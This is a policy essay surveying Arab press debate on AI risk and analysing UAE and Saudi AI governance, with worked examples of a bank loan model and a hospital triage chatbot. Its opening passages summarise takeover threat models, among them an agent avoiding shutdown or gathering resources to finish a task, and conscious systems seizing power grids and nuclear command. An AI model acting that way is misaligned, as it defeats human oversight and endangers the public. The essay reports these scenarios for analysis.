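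Tarabulsi, like the Okaz columnist who wrote about the off switch, thinks a system could be dangerous without hating people, and dismisses talk of evil machines as the language of films. Massad explains Hinton's view that an agent could cause harm without malice, because it may work out that it needs more resources, or must avoid being switched off, to finish its task. Al-Rodhan also thinks indifference could be enough, but he goes on to imagine conscious systems with a will to dominate, which could seize power grids, banks and nuclear command systems.

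Al-Rodhan also discusses the moral status of machines, which the newspaper columnists do not address. He thinks machines will deserve moral consideration if they ever have experiences of their own, but that giving full moral status to beings that are not vulnerable or accountable could weaken the idea of human dignity.

Some writers are more suspicious of the warnings. An article on 1 October in Asharq Al-Awsat, the newspaper that Abu Shakra helps to run, accuses AI companies of putting on a show of responsibility because they fear restrictive laws. That motive could explain a chief executive's speech about safety, but it does not fit Coxon well, because he had left his company and given up his shares.

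Al-Shamrani takes a middle position. He starts with an essay in Rolling Stone by Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who says that talk of extinction has drawn attention away from job losses, disinformation, bias and harm to children. Al-Shamrani does not dismiss the danger of extinction, and wants each risk to receive attention according to the evidence for it and its likely effects. But he is most afraid that people will gradually give up their ability to think, choose and decide.

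He supports this with a 2025 study in which researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who had more confidence in themselves reported more. Al-Shamrani notes that the workers assessed themselves and that the study does not prove AI weakened their thinking. The workers may also have checked less when a task was easy.

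He proposes redesigning teaching and exams so that students still have to reason, and training managers to question a recommendation before they approve it. This is sensible whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction. Weighing risks by their evidence is harder to defend when the most conclusive evidence would be the disaster itself, the dilemma the Al Bayan column described. Al-Shamrani's fear and Coxon's may also be connected, because officials who had stopped checking an AI system's work would be slow to notice that they were losing control of it.

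### Rivalry and monopoly

Chebaro thinks governments are the main obstacle to restraint. In his view, they want powerful AI because it is dangerous, and if one country slows down, another can catch up. He cites Trump's claim of a conspiracy against AI and China's state-backed Global Times, which called the warnings about AI a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. He calls Bill Gates's proposal to reserve 40 per cent of occupations for people bizarre, because competitive markets do not work that way.

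This race is bleaker than the game in which two countries choose whether to slow down, because both players in that game wanted to avoid disaster. If a government values AI partly for its ability to disable an enemy's water supply or banks, some of what makes AI dangerous is also a reason to build it.

But Chebaro also writes that moratoriums and conventions eventually constrained the nuclear threat. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they signed the first of those agreements, so rivalry does not rule out restraint. Chebaro calls more cooperation the simple solution, though he considers a strict multilateral agreement far-fetched.

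The Al Jazeera essayist puts more of the blame on the people who own the technology. The essayist sees the real danger as autocratic regimes and billionaires monopolising AI's most advanced abilities, and does not consider AI itself humanity's enemy. Some technology companies have budgets larger than the output of entire countries. They also attract so many of the best researchers that developing countries remain only consumers of the technology.

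The essayist turns for moral support to Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, dealt with AI in May 2026. The pope wants public laws and international cooperation to bring AI under society's control. The essay cites no Islamic authority, which is surprising given its Arabic-speaking audience.

Some of the essayist's own evidence suggests that a monopoly is less likely. The essayist writes that Chinese developers have narrowed the performance gap with American ones to 2.7 per cent, and that DeepSeek's open models are forty times cheaper than American alternatives. A billionaire cannot easily monopolise a model that anyone can download. Computing power is still concentrated, however, and a ministry needs hardware to run even a free model. The essayist, writing for a state-funded outlet, names no Arab government among the autocrats.

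### Gaza, Lebanon and military AI

The Al Jazeera essay treats the use of AI in war as a present danger. It says that Israeli conduct in Gaza and Lebanon has shown how AI can become a weapon of mass destruction, and it cites the pope's objection to letting machines decide who lives and dies. It does not describe any of the systems involved.

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that a person often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, although checks had found that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, it included about 3,700 people by mistake. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said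 that its systems were only tools for analysts.

The essayist wants the Security Council to forbid weapons from making lethal decisions on their own. But according to the officers, a human approved the targets Lavender produced, so such a ban might not have covered Lavender. An effective rule would have to define human control. It could, for example, require an officer to confirm each target from a second, independent source and keep a record that investigators could inspect.

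Any of the council's five permanent members could also veto a binding rule. They include both leading AI powers, and the United States has often used its veto to protect Israel.

Columnists writing about Coxon give war much less attention. Al-Rodhan discusses it in general terms, warning that very fast autonomous systems could undermine nuclear deterrence and make it unclear who is responsible for an attack. In the Abu Dhabi newspaper Al-Ittihad, a director at a Washington think tank writes that military AI in the wrong hands could make the world less stable, but does not mention Gaza or any other war.

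### Investment, liability and tests in Arabic

Sengupta admits that AI seems a strange subject when an Iranian proxy is threatening the region, but he argues that decisions about it will affect jobs and security in the Gulf for decades. He thinks the GCC states' enormous investments should give them a say in how the technology develops. He wants companies to disclose failures and test results, and to let outside experts raise concerns without fear of punishment. He also warns that punishing companies for admitting dangers would encourage secrecy.

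He does not explain how investment would lead to influence. A sovereign fund could ask an AI company for a board seat or access to safety tests, or attach conditions to its next payment. The fund's bargaining power would depend on how easily the company could find the money elsewhere, and a fund that wants a high return may prefer speed to caution. Egypt and Jordan have little to invest, so they would gain no influence this way.

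Sengupta considers extinction by 2030 deeply disputed and is more immediately concerned about work. He cites a Stanford University study from August 2026, which found a widening employment gap among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers were hiring fewer of them. The researchers found no sign of job losses across the economy. The pattern could be harder to see in the Gulf, where a foreign worker who loses a job usually has to find another sponsor or leave. If these workers leave, AI could reduce employment without raising the unemployment rate.

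Tarabulsi is more interested in who pays when an AI agent does harm. Courts traditionally look for an act, a person responsible, an injury and a causal link between them. But an agent may take dozens of small decisions to reach its goal, and the developer, the company that supplied it, the user who set the goal and the organisation that gave it too much access may each have contributed only part of what led to the harm.

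Al-Shamrani cites a simpler case, in which a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 held Air Canada responsible for false information its website's chatbot gave a customer about a refund. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to separate its own responsibility from the chatbot's. The airline ran the website and sold the ticket, so the customer knew whom to pursue. For the longer chains of decisions Tarabulsi describes, a legislature could require the organisation that used the agent to compensate the victim, then let it recover some of the money from the developer. The victim would not have to work out which decision caused the harm.

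Abdel-Malek's proposal is the most practical. He writes that Arabic, with its dialects and contexts, needs safety tests designed by researchers who know the language, and that Arab countries should share alerts about breaches and train response teams. He worries about a fabricated recording of a preacher, or a fake picture circulated between two feuding communities, because a rumour can spread in minutes and the denial may come too late. He also describes a synthetic voice being used to trick a family into transferring its savings.

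A developer that has tested a model mostly in English cannot assume it will refuse the same request in Moroccan or Iraqi Arabic. Testers could write each harmful request in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and in several spoken dialects, then compare how often the model refuses. They would also need harmless requests, because the word *shahid*, or martyr, appears in condolences and ordinary news reports as well as in extremist propaganda. A model that refused every request containing the word would be unhelpful to millions of users. A university in Cairo or Abu Dhabi could begin this work without waiting for a treaty, at least on models it can download or use online.

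Al-Qarni had recommended local research in 2024 for a different reason. He thought systems from the West or East Asia might make decisions that conflicted with Arab culture and ethics. He did not want the region to develop AI in isolation, and suggested ethical guidelines for judging foreign systems. His idea is harder to test than Abdel-Malek's, because nearly everyone agrees that a model should not help a fraudster. Al-Qarni writes as though Arabs shared one set of values, but they disagree about religion, politics and family life.

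### Reliance on Western sources

Most of the evidence in these columns comes from the West. Abdel-Malek draws on a Harvard Gazette article about a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Al-Shamrani on an American magazine and a Canadian tribunal, and Abu Shakra on an argument between two American public figures. None of the columnists quotes an Arab AI researcher or describes an actual AI failure in an Arab ministry or company. News coverage follows the same pattern. Al Jazeera's *الذكاء الاصطناعي 2026.. ثورة الرفاهية التي يدفع ثمنها الإنسان* ("AI 2026: the comfort revolution for which humans pay") surveys AI's harms using reports from American, British, French and Israeli media.

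This is partly because most frontier developers are American, and so are many of the insiders who speak out. Press ownership probably contributes too. Abu Shakra warns about companies that scan faces and predict people's intentions, but his political examples are all Western and he does not mention surveillance in the Gulf. The Saudi group that owns Asharq Al-Awsat also owns Arab News and Al Majalla, so counting titles overstates the range of independent opinion.

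Arab writers contribute most clearly when they start from a risk that Western commentators might miss, such as a forged sermon in a divided town. Al-Rodhan's essay, by contrast, contains little that is specific to the region.

### Public opinion

Chebaro writes that people on the street would roll their eyes in despair at the uncertainties AI brings, but he cites no poll. The survey of trust in AI that Microsoft cited in praise of the UAE suggests a more positive mood there. Both may be accurate, because someone can trust a chatbot to draft a letter and still worry about losing a job to it.

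*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, including about 1,000 each in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In the emerging economies, a group that includes all three, 57 per cent of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced economies. Across all 47 countries, 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, so trust in AI does not imply a wish to leave companies unregulated.

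The 57 per cent figure is an average that also covers China, India and Brazil, so it is not a measure of opinion in Cairo or Riyadh. The interviews ended in January 2025, about 20 months before Coxon resigned, so they cannot show whether his warning changed anyone's mind.

With 1,000 respondents, chance alone can move a result by about three percentage points in either direction. Online panels can introduce a much larger error, because people who join them tend to be more comfortable with technology. Suppose 80 per cent of Egyptians who use generative AI trust it, but only 40 per cent of other Egyptians do. Microsoft estimates that 14.8 per cent of working-age Egyptians use it, so overall trust would be about 46 per cent. If half of an online panel were users, the survey result would be 60 per cent, and adding more people from the same panel would not correct the error.

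In the UAE, where most residents are foreigners, an online panel can reach office workers more easily than labourers in company housing. A national figure may therefore reveal little about either Emirati citizens or the poorest migrants. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government strongly promotes. Face-to-face interviews with a random sample, in Arabic and the main languages of migrant workers, would reach many of the people online panels miss, but respondents might be even more guarded with an interviewer present.

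## The United Arab Emirates: regulating uses and not the technology

In October 2023, five months after he called for a global coalition to regulate AI, Omar Al Olama told a conference in Dubai that the international discussion of AI governance was a "non-starter". "You cannot govern AI," he said, and proposed governing its use cases instead. The Dubai Future Foundation, the state body that organised the event, reports in *Omar Sultan Al Olama* that he also urged countries to agree on AI governance sooner than they had on climate change.

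He explained some of his reasoning to TIME the same year. He said that AI is many technologies and that people go wrong when they look for one answer to all of them. Even a single technology has different effects in different places. Self-driving cars suit the UAE, which has new roads, but could do more harm in a country with a million truck drivers. A country about to hold elections has more reason to worry about language models that spread misinformation.

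In the same interview he said that nobody could govern AI "on an island" and that the world needed a treaty that included everyone. He wanted a body like the United Nations in which Chinese, American and Emirati scientists would work out what the most advanced systems can do. This suggests that an international body would follow the technology while each government decided what people may do with it.

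His comparison with uranium conflicts with his position, because nuclear inspectors monitor the technology itself. An AI treaty that worked the same way would require what he said in Dubai was impossible. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for his position, because it defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A factory may make a toxic chemical for dye but not for an artillery shell. Even so, the convention's inspectors track the most dangerous chemicals whatever their stated purpose.

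Al Olama has since moved further towards regulating uses. Zawya reported that at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, he called for governance to shift from the technology to its impact and outcomes, and away from individual models.

### What each instrument binds

Al Olama's appointment in 2017 placed no duty on companies, and neither did the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications, which followed in 2020, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

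The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 dates from October 2017. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the strategy aims to make the UAE a global leader by 2031, with AI used in health care, education, transport, energy and government services. It guides ministries, but hospitals and software companies have no legal duty to follow it.

The 2021 data protection law binds companies and took effect on 2 January 2022, but Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* notes that the government has still not issued the executive regulations. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) explains that these regulations would settle how companies may justify their use of data, what rights people have, when data may leave the country and how to report a breach. Without them, enforcement has been "elusive".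 More than four years on, companies have a legal duty to protect their customers' data but little official guidance on what that duty involves.

The law also has large gaps. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE’s new federal data protection law*, the law does not apply to government data or to the authorities that process personal data, including the security services and courts. It also excludes health, banking and credit data where other legislation covers them, and free zones with their own data laws, such as the Dubai International Financial Centre.

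The government's *UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has 12 principles, among them safety, privacy, transparency, human oversight and "peaceful coexistence with AI". Most of its sentences describe what the UAE values or hopes for. On safety, for example, the country "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks", but the charter does not specify who decides whether a system is risky or what happens if its owner keeps it running. It names no enforcement body and no penalty. Its last principle stresses compliance with treaties and local laws, which already apply.

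The newest and most detailed instrument is the AI guidance that the Central Bank of the UAE issued in February 2026 for every financial institution it licenses, from banks and insurers to exchange houses. The bank's announcement, CBUAE (2026), lists accountability, fairness, transparency, human oversight and data management as the core principles. The guidance is not legally binding, but it sets out what the central bank, as supervisor, expects of these institutions.

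### A loan application

Suppose a bank in Abu Dhabi buys a scoring model from a foreign supplier and uses it to decide on personal loans. A nurse from the Philippines applies, and the model recommends refusing the loan.

The guidance gives a loan application as an example of a "high-impact decision", according to the definition quoted in Axxion's *The CBUAE AI Guidance Note* (2026), a paper by a Dubai company that handles motor insurance claims. Before she applied, the bank should have listed the model in an inventory with its purpose and a risk rating. It should also test the model for bias every year and whenever the model changes materially. A test might compare applicants with the same income and repayment record, and show that the model approves 72 per cent of those from one country and 54 per cent of those from another. This can happen even if the bank never gave the model anyone's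 nationality, because an employer's name or a home district can stand in for it. Hadef & Partners' *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE* (2026) calls this problem proxy discrimination. If the gap turns out to be discriminatory, the bank should stop using the model.

The bank should also tell the nurse, in plain Arabic and English, that it uses AI, and explain the decision. The guidance mentions SHAP, a method that calculates how much each fact the model used moved an applicant's score above or below the average. If the average is 70 and the nurse scores 52, SHAP might attribute minus 12 points to her short time in the job, minus 9 to existing debts and plus 3 to her salary, which together account for the 18-point difference. If the bank has her debts wrong, she now knows what to correct. SHAP explains only how the model arrived at her score, so it cannot show whether a short time in a job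 is a fair reason to refuse a nurse.

She can then ask for a person to review the decision. Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* describes the guidance's three degrees of human involvement. A human "in the loop" approves or rejects each recommendation. A human "on the loop" watches an autonomous system and can step in. A system with the human "out of the loop" is acceptable only for low-risk processes that do not materially affect customers. Hadef & Partners conclude that a fully automated refusal without the possibility of human intervention is unlikely to satisfy the central bank.

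Human review can still be a formality. A loan officer checking 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably agree with the model most of the time. A supervisor could check for this by asking how often reviewers overturn the model and whether they were right to do so.

A bank remains responsible for a model it buys from a supplier, so it should secure the right to audit the supplier and be able to shut the model off immediately.

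If the bank does none of this, the nurse could not rely on the guidance as she could on a statute, because it is worded with "should" almost throughout. She could use the CBUAE's separate Consumer Protection Standards, which are mandatory and include rules on complaints. The central bank can also treat a failure to follow guidance as evidence of bad management. Axxion says that an insurer could be fined up to 100 million dirhams (about $27 million) on that basis under the insurance law. Axxion promotes its own services in the paper and has some interest in making the guidance sound strict, but it concedes that nobody knows how far enforcement will go in 2026.

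The data protection law may add little to banks' obligations, because it excludes credit data covered by separate legislation. For other data, it gives people a right to object to automated decisions that seriously affect them. Hadef & Partners nevertheless advise banks to comply with the law when they deploy AI, which is the cautious approach.

Suppose a federal ministry uses the same model to decide which families receive housing support. The central bank does not license ministries, and the data law exempts them. A refused family would have to rely on the ministry's own complaints procedure and general administrative law, even though losing a home matters more than losing a personal loan.

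### AI in the Cabinet and in law-making

The federal government is using AI at the highest level. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that from January 2026 a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would be an advisory member of the Cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies. It would analyse decisions as ministers took them and offer technical advice.

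The published human check is that the role is advisory, so ministers still decide. The announcement did not say who would test the advice, or whether the minutes would show when ministers followed it. If an adviser recommended a subsidy cut based on a wrong forecast, a later inquiry would need to find out whether anyone had questioned the forecast.

The Cabinet had approved an AI system for law-making two months earlier. The system links federal and local laws to court rulings and government services, so that it can track a law's effects and suggest amendments. The government expected it to shorten the legislative process by up to 70 per cent. Al Olama told the Geneva meeting that it would improve the quality of laws as well as speed up drafting.

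Software does much of this work well. A drafter who changes the definition of "employee" in one law must find every other law that relies on the old one, and software can search them all in seconds. The danger is a plausible mistake, such as a cross-reference to an article with a slightly different meaning. In the UAE, people still have to approve the text. Under the constitution, the Cabinet drafts a bill, the Federal National Council discusses it, and the president and the rulers of the emirates ratify it. But the council is advisory, half its members are appointed, and the government can issue decree-laws while it is not in session. A country with an adversarial parliament has more readers with a motive to find such mistakes. The UAE could make up for some of this missing scrutiny by publishing drafts for comment and marking the passages that AI wrote.

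### Half of government by 2028

In April 2026 the UAE pledged to move half of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents, which would give AI more than an advisory role. The Dubai Media Office describes "autonomous execution and decision-making" and quotes Sheikh Mohammed as saying that AI can run a series of actions "without human intervention".

It does describe some supervision. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed oversees the programme, and a taskforce under Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, runs it. Ministries will introduce agents in phases, with continuous assessment of their performance and impact. At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a guide to digital projects that recommends feasibility studies and pilots.

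These checks apply to the programme as a whole. The announcement does not mention any checks on individual decisions, such as rules on whether an official must approve an agent's finding before it costs someone money, how a person can appeal, or which decisions an agent may never take alone. It also does not explain how the government will count the half. An agent that books appointments and one that audits taxes could each count as one service, even though only the tax agent can ruin a business.

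The omission is more serious because the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopt the change. A minister who holds back an agent for another three months of testing may be rated lower for it, even if the delay is the right decision.

Counting only successful appeals could understate how often agents make mistakes. If agents made a million decisions a year and got 1 per cent wrong, 10,000 people would receive a wrong decision. If one in ten of them appealed and every appeal succeeded, 9,000 errors would remain. A ministry that counted only successful appeals would report an error rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. To estimate the real rate, officials would have to recheck a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody complained about.

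So far the state has published more detailed expectations for banks' loan models than for its own AI agents. The central bank's guidance would be a sensible starting point for the ministries, because it already separates decisions a machine may make alone from those that need a person, and gives customers a way to reach that person.

### The case for light rules

There are good reasons to regulate uses. A language model that drafts advertisements and also reads X-rays poses different risks in each use, and a health regulator knows more about the medical risks than a general AI agency would. A rule that limits fully automated loan refusals will also outlast the current generation of models. The UAE has little power over foreign developers but a great deal over the banks, clinics and ministries that use their products.

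Al Olama also gave TIME a commercial reason. He said the UAE could not compete with the United States and China, but could move quickly, become the place where companies test AI under supervision, and then share its findings with the rest of the world. He thought it was healthy for Europe, China and the United States to take different approaches, because nobody would get it right the first time.

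The UAE's record on speed is mixed. The central bank produced usable guidance while AI was spreading fast through finance. Pinsent Masons cite a survey by the regulator of Dubai's financial free zone, which found that the use of generative AI among financial institutions rose by 166 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The data law, however, has been without its regulations since 2022. The government presumably had the capacity to write them, given that it plans to automate half its operations in two years. In the meantime, companies are filling the gap themselves. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) told clients that they had to self-regulate in the absence of clear regulation, so safeguards depend on how careful each company is.

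*UAE among Gulf's most advanced AI governance environments* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the online learning company Coursera put the UAE in its top tier for AI governance, alongside Saudi Arabia, partly because of "binding federal law". This praise needs some caution. Coursera sells AI training, and its report recommends more of it. Ibrahim's article appeared in Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, and does not mention the missing regulations.

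### The printing press

Al Olama's best-known argument against heavy rules compares AI to the printing press. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports his speech at a Fortune forum in Abu Dhabi that November. "We overregulated a technology, which was the printing press," he said, claiming that the Middle East had banned it for 200 years. In his account, calligraphers warned the Ottoman sultan that they would lose their jobs, religious scholars feared false copies of the Quran, and advisers wanted to see how printing affected other societies first. He compared these fears to today's worries about unemployment, misinformation and the unknown.

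Historians have largely abandoned the claim that Ottoman sultans banned printing. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story of a ban by two sultans to a rumour from early modern Europe. Ottoman writers took it up in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians made it seem settled. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* calls the supposed bans of 1485 and 1515 unfounded. Jewish refugees from Spain printed a book of religious law in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenian and Greek presses followed in 1567 and 1627. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* reports that a Christian deacon in Aleppo printed a psalter in Arabic script in 1706.

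The first Turkish press did not open in Istanbul until 1727, under Ibrahim Müteferrika. İstanbul Tarihi attributes the delay mainly to a small reading public. Müteferrika's press printed 12,500 copies of 17 works between 1729 and 1742, about 735 copies of each, and poor sales contributed to its closure after his death. Readers used to fine calligraphy also found early Arabic type ugly. Fear for jobs may have played some part. In one account, which nobody can verify, scholars blocked a seventeenth-century press to protect the scribes. Some scholars still think official restrictions mattered more.

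The Ottoman printing rules of 1727 are a problem for Al Olama's argument. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) describes a ruling by the empire's chief religious authority that allowed the press but excluded books on Islamic law, theology, Quranic commentary and the sayings of the Prophet. The ruling also assigned three religious scholars to check printed books for mistakes. The Ottomans thus accepted the technology, restricted certain uses and added human oversight, which is close to what Al Olama recommends for AI. Başaran also shows that religious scholars and calligraphers, whom Al Olama blames, later did much of the work of running the imperial press.

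Excessive rules can still hold a country back, and Al Olama could find better examples. But even if printing had really been banned, that would be an argument against banning AI, which few governments propose. It would do little to help a regulator decide whether to require a safety test. Elsewhere in the speech he was more moderate, calling for better-trained regulators and for help for workers who have to change jobs or retire early.

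### Dangers that arise before anyone uses a model

Critics of use-based regulation object that some of the worst dangers arise before anyone uses a model. Suppose a developer in Abu Dhabi trains a general model and discovers that it is very good at breaking into hospital networks. No bank, clinic or ministry uses it yet, so no sector regulator has a reason to examine it. But an intruder could steal the model, or the developer's engineers could give it wide access to company systems during testing and lose control of it. The company could also publish it for anyone to download, as the Technology Innovation Institute did with Falcon. A health regulator's rules for hospitals would not stop a criminal from running it.

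The central bank's off switch has the same limit. It lets a bank stop using a model, but the model keeps running at the developer and at every other customer.

Part of the EU's AI Act instead regulates models themselves, whatever customers do with them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and requires the developer to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. This threshold is crude, like any limit on computing, but a regulator can apply it before anyone has been hurt.

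Al Olama's speech in Geneva comes closest to an Emirati reply. If governments should focus on impact and outcomes, as he argued, the model that worries the critics becomes a public matter only when it affects people. This is reasonable for most AI, since a model that never leaves the laboratory rarely harms anyone outside it. The approach fails where the first bad outcome could be too large to correct, and in those cases Al Olama's own comparison with uranium supports regulating the technology before it causes harm.

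Emirati officials could draw on his earlier remarks to make a better reply. They could argue that the UAE cannot inspect laboratories in California, so an international body should monitor frontier models while national regulators deal with uses. This position would be coherent if an international body had the power to inspect, but none does. Until one does, the UAE's own developers would be bound only by voluntary promises about testing.

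The government could act sooner as a customer. It needs models for half of its operations, and it could refuse to buy from any developer that does not share the results of pre-release safety tests. This would be a rule about use, in keeping with Al Olama's doctrine, but it would also affect what developers do before release. It would give the government no leverage over developers that sell nothing to the UAE.

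## Saudi Arabia's national framework for managing AI risk

On 14 July 2026 the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) announced its National Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework, intended to give ministries, hospitals and companies a single method for judging the AI they use. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's guide, *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, it applies to all public and private organisations in the kingdom. The framework concentrates on high-impact systems, including large language models.

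Despite its wide scope, the framework is not compulsory. Gowling WLG describes it as a flexible, practical guide and mentions no penalty for ignoring it. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* confirms that the country has no AI-specific law, since the draft AI Hub Law of 2025 was about hosting foreign data. Foreign companies could easily think the framework is stricter, because International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT*, a US government notice, told American exporters that a draft of it outlined "compliance requirements".

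The framework may still matter in court. Gowling WLG expects the framework's accountability principles to influence future enforcement and liability decisions. A judge deciding whether a hospital was careless could reasonably ask why it skipped a procedure that the national authority had published.

### Unpredictable systems

SDAIA defines AI risk as a combination of how likely harm is, how bad it could be, and how uncertain the model's behaviour is with new data and in new surroundings. Most older software, such as a payroll program, behaves the same way from one day to the next, but a language model may answer the same question differently twice or fail on a phrasing that no tester tried.

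The framework gives several reasons for this. Training data may not match real use, and performance drifts as the world changes or the developer updates the model. Large models have so many internal decision points that people struggle to predict or explain their behaviour, and the models sometimes show abilities nobody expected. Many organisations also buy their models from suppliers who disclose little.

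SDAIA relies mainly on monitoring systems after launch, because controlled tests rarely capture the full range of real conditions. It sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. For example, a bank that cannot interpret its model has a procedure for recording the problem, but no standard for deciding when a model is too opaque to use.

### The ethics principles and their four levels

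SDAIA issued the final version of its AI Ethics Principles in September 2023. The seven principles cover fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. *Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia* (Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker, 2024) describes four levels of risk, which closely resemble those in the EU's AI Act.

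| SDAIA's level | What SDAIA expects | Nearest level in the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no risk, such as a spam filter | Ethical practice, as a recommendation | Minimal risk, with no special duties for the system |
| Limited risk | Compliance with the principles | Transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine |
| High risk | Compliance, plus formal assessments that the system meets its requirements | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and formal assessment |
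| Unacceptable risk, such as social profiling or exploiting children | A ban | A ban |

SDAIA's principles resemble the EU's law less closely in practice. The EU's law lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. SDAIA's principles describe high-risk systems as a threat to basic rights but, according to Meenagh and colleagues, give no examples. SDAIA can award badges to organisations that follow its principles, whereas the EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a banned use of AI.

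Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia* notes that the principles describe SDAIA as an "enforcement authority". Meenagh and colleagues, writing in January 2024, knew of no power to enforce the principles themselves, although a company that ignored them might also break another law. LegalCommunity MENA's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles 2.0* reports that SDAIA removed a waiver in a later version, which suggests that it wants no AI project to be exempt from ethical considerations.

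The principles also forbid using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, a ban that seems hard to reconcile with Riyadh's park cameras. City officials could answer that the cameras fall short of mass surveillance, but only someone independent of the state could settle that dispute by applying the principles. Pericàs Riera cites critics who accuse some Arab governments of ethicswashing because they endorse ethical frameworks but keep broad security exceptions at home.

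In April 2026 SDAIA also consulted on a draft Responsible AI Policy with another set of four risk levels: critical, high, limited and low. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) reports that the policy would require companies to register some AI applications and submit high-risk systems to audits. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation on draft Responsible AI* (2026), developers would have to put a watermark in all AI outputs. Text is hard to watermark. A developer can make a model favour certain words in a pattern that software detects later, but a short answer contains too few words to show the pattern, and paraphrasing can remove it.

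### A chatbot for patients

Suppose a private hospital group in Riyadh wants an Arabic chatbot, built on a foreign company's model, that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or rest at home.

Under the ethics principles, the hospital has to choose the bot's risk level itself. A bot that only booked appointments would probably be limited risk, while one that might send home a patient who is having a heart attack should count as high risk. The hospital then appoints people to four roles. The head of the organisation or its chief data officer takes overall responsibility, a compliance officer checks the bot against other rules, a responsible AI officer manages the daily work, and an assessor audits the system.

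SDAIA's ethics guide for executives (2024) also advises telling patients that they are talking to a machine and letting them question its answers. If the hospital cannot explain how the model reached an answer, it should at least explain the system's general purpose or the factors most likely to have influenced the answer. The system's data should also represent the people affected, which here means testing the bot on spoken dialects. A patient from Jazan may describe chest pain in words that a model trained on formal Arabic misinterprets.

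The 2026 framework then takes the hospital through a cycle of five phases.

The hospital first sets the context and scope. It records that the bot may advise patients on where to seek care but may not prescribe drugs. It maps where patients' messages go, including any copies that reach the supplier, and marks where a nurse must step in. It also decides which changes, such as a new version of the model, require a new risk check.

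Next, staff identify the risks under SDAIA's seven categories: bias and harm, privacy and security, misinformation, harmful use, human-machine interaction, social and environmental effects, and safety and limitations. For each risk, they record whether a person or the system would cause it, whether it would be deliberate, and whether it could appear before or after launch. For example, they would record a missed emergency as an unintended failure of the system after launch, and a thief stealing patients' messages as a deliberate act.

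The third phase is assessment. Staff rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 4 and multiply the two.

| Chance per year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
| Unlikely, 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Likely, 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
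| Near-certain, 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

Suppose the hospital's bot handles 200,000 conversations a year and misses an emergency once in every 20,000. The hospital should expect about ten missed emergencies a year, and at least one is near-certain. Because the scale measures the chance per year, an assessor should not rate the error as rare just because it affects only 0.005 per cent of conversations. SDAIA reserves the catastrophic rating for cases such as threats to public safety or large leaks of sensitive data, so the hospital might rate a missed emergency as high impact, for a score of 12.

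In the treatment phase, the hospital can avoid the risk by limiting the bot to bookings, reduce it with safeguards, transfer part of it through insurance or a contract with the supplier, or accept what remains. A contract would not relieve the hospital of its duties. As a safeguard, the bot could give the ambulance number to anyone who mentions chest pain or trouble breathing, regardless of the model's output. Each safeguard needs an owner, a deadline and a measure of success. Managers then score the risk again and decide whether to approve the bot, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it.

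If the new rule catches nine in ten of the emergencies now missed, the expected number missed falls from ten a year to one. But the chance of missing at least one in a year is still about 63 per cent, so the score stays at 12, and a director who looked only at the score would think the rule had achieved nothing. To reach the medium band, the hospital would have to cut missed emergencies to about one every ten years.

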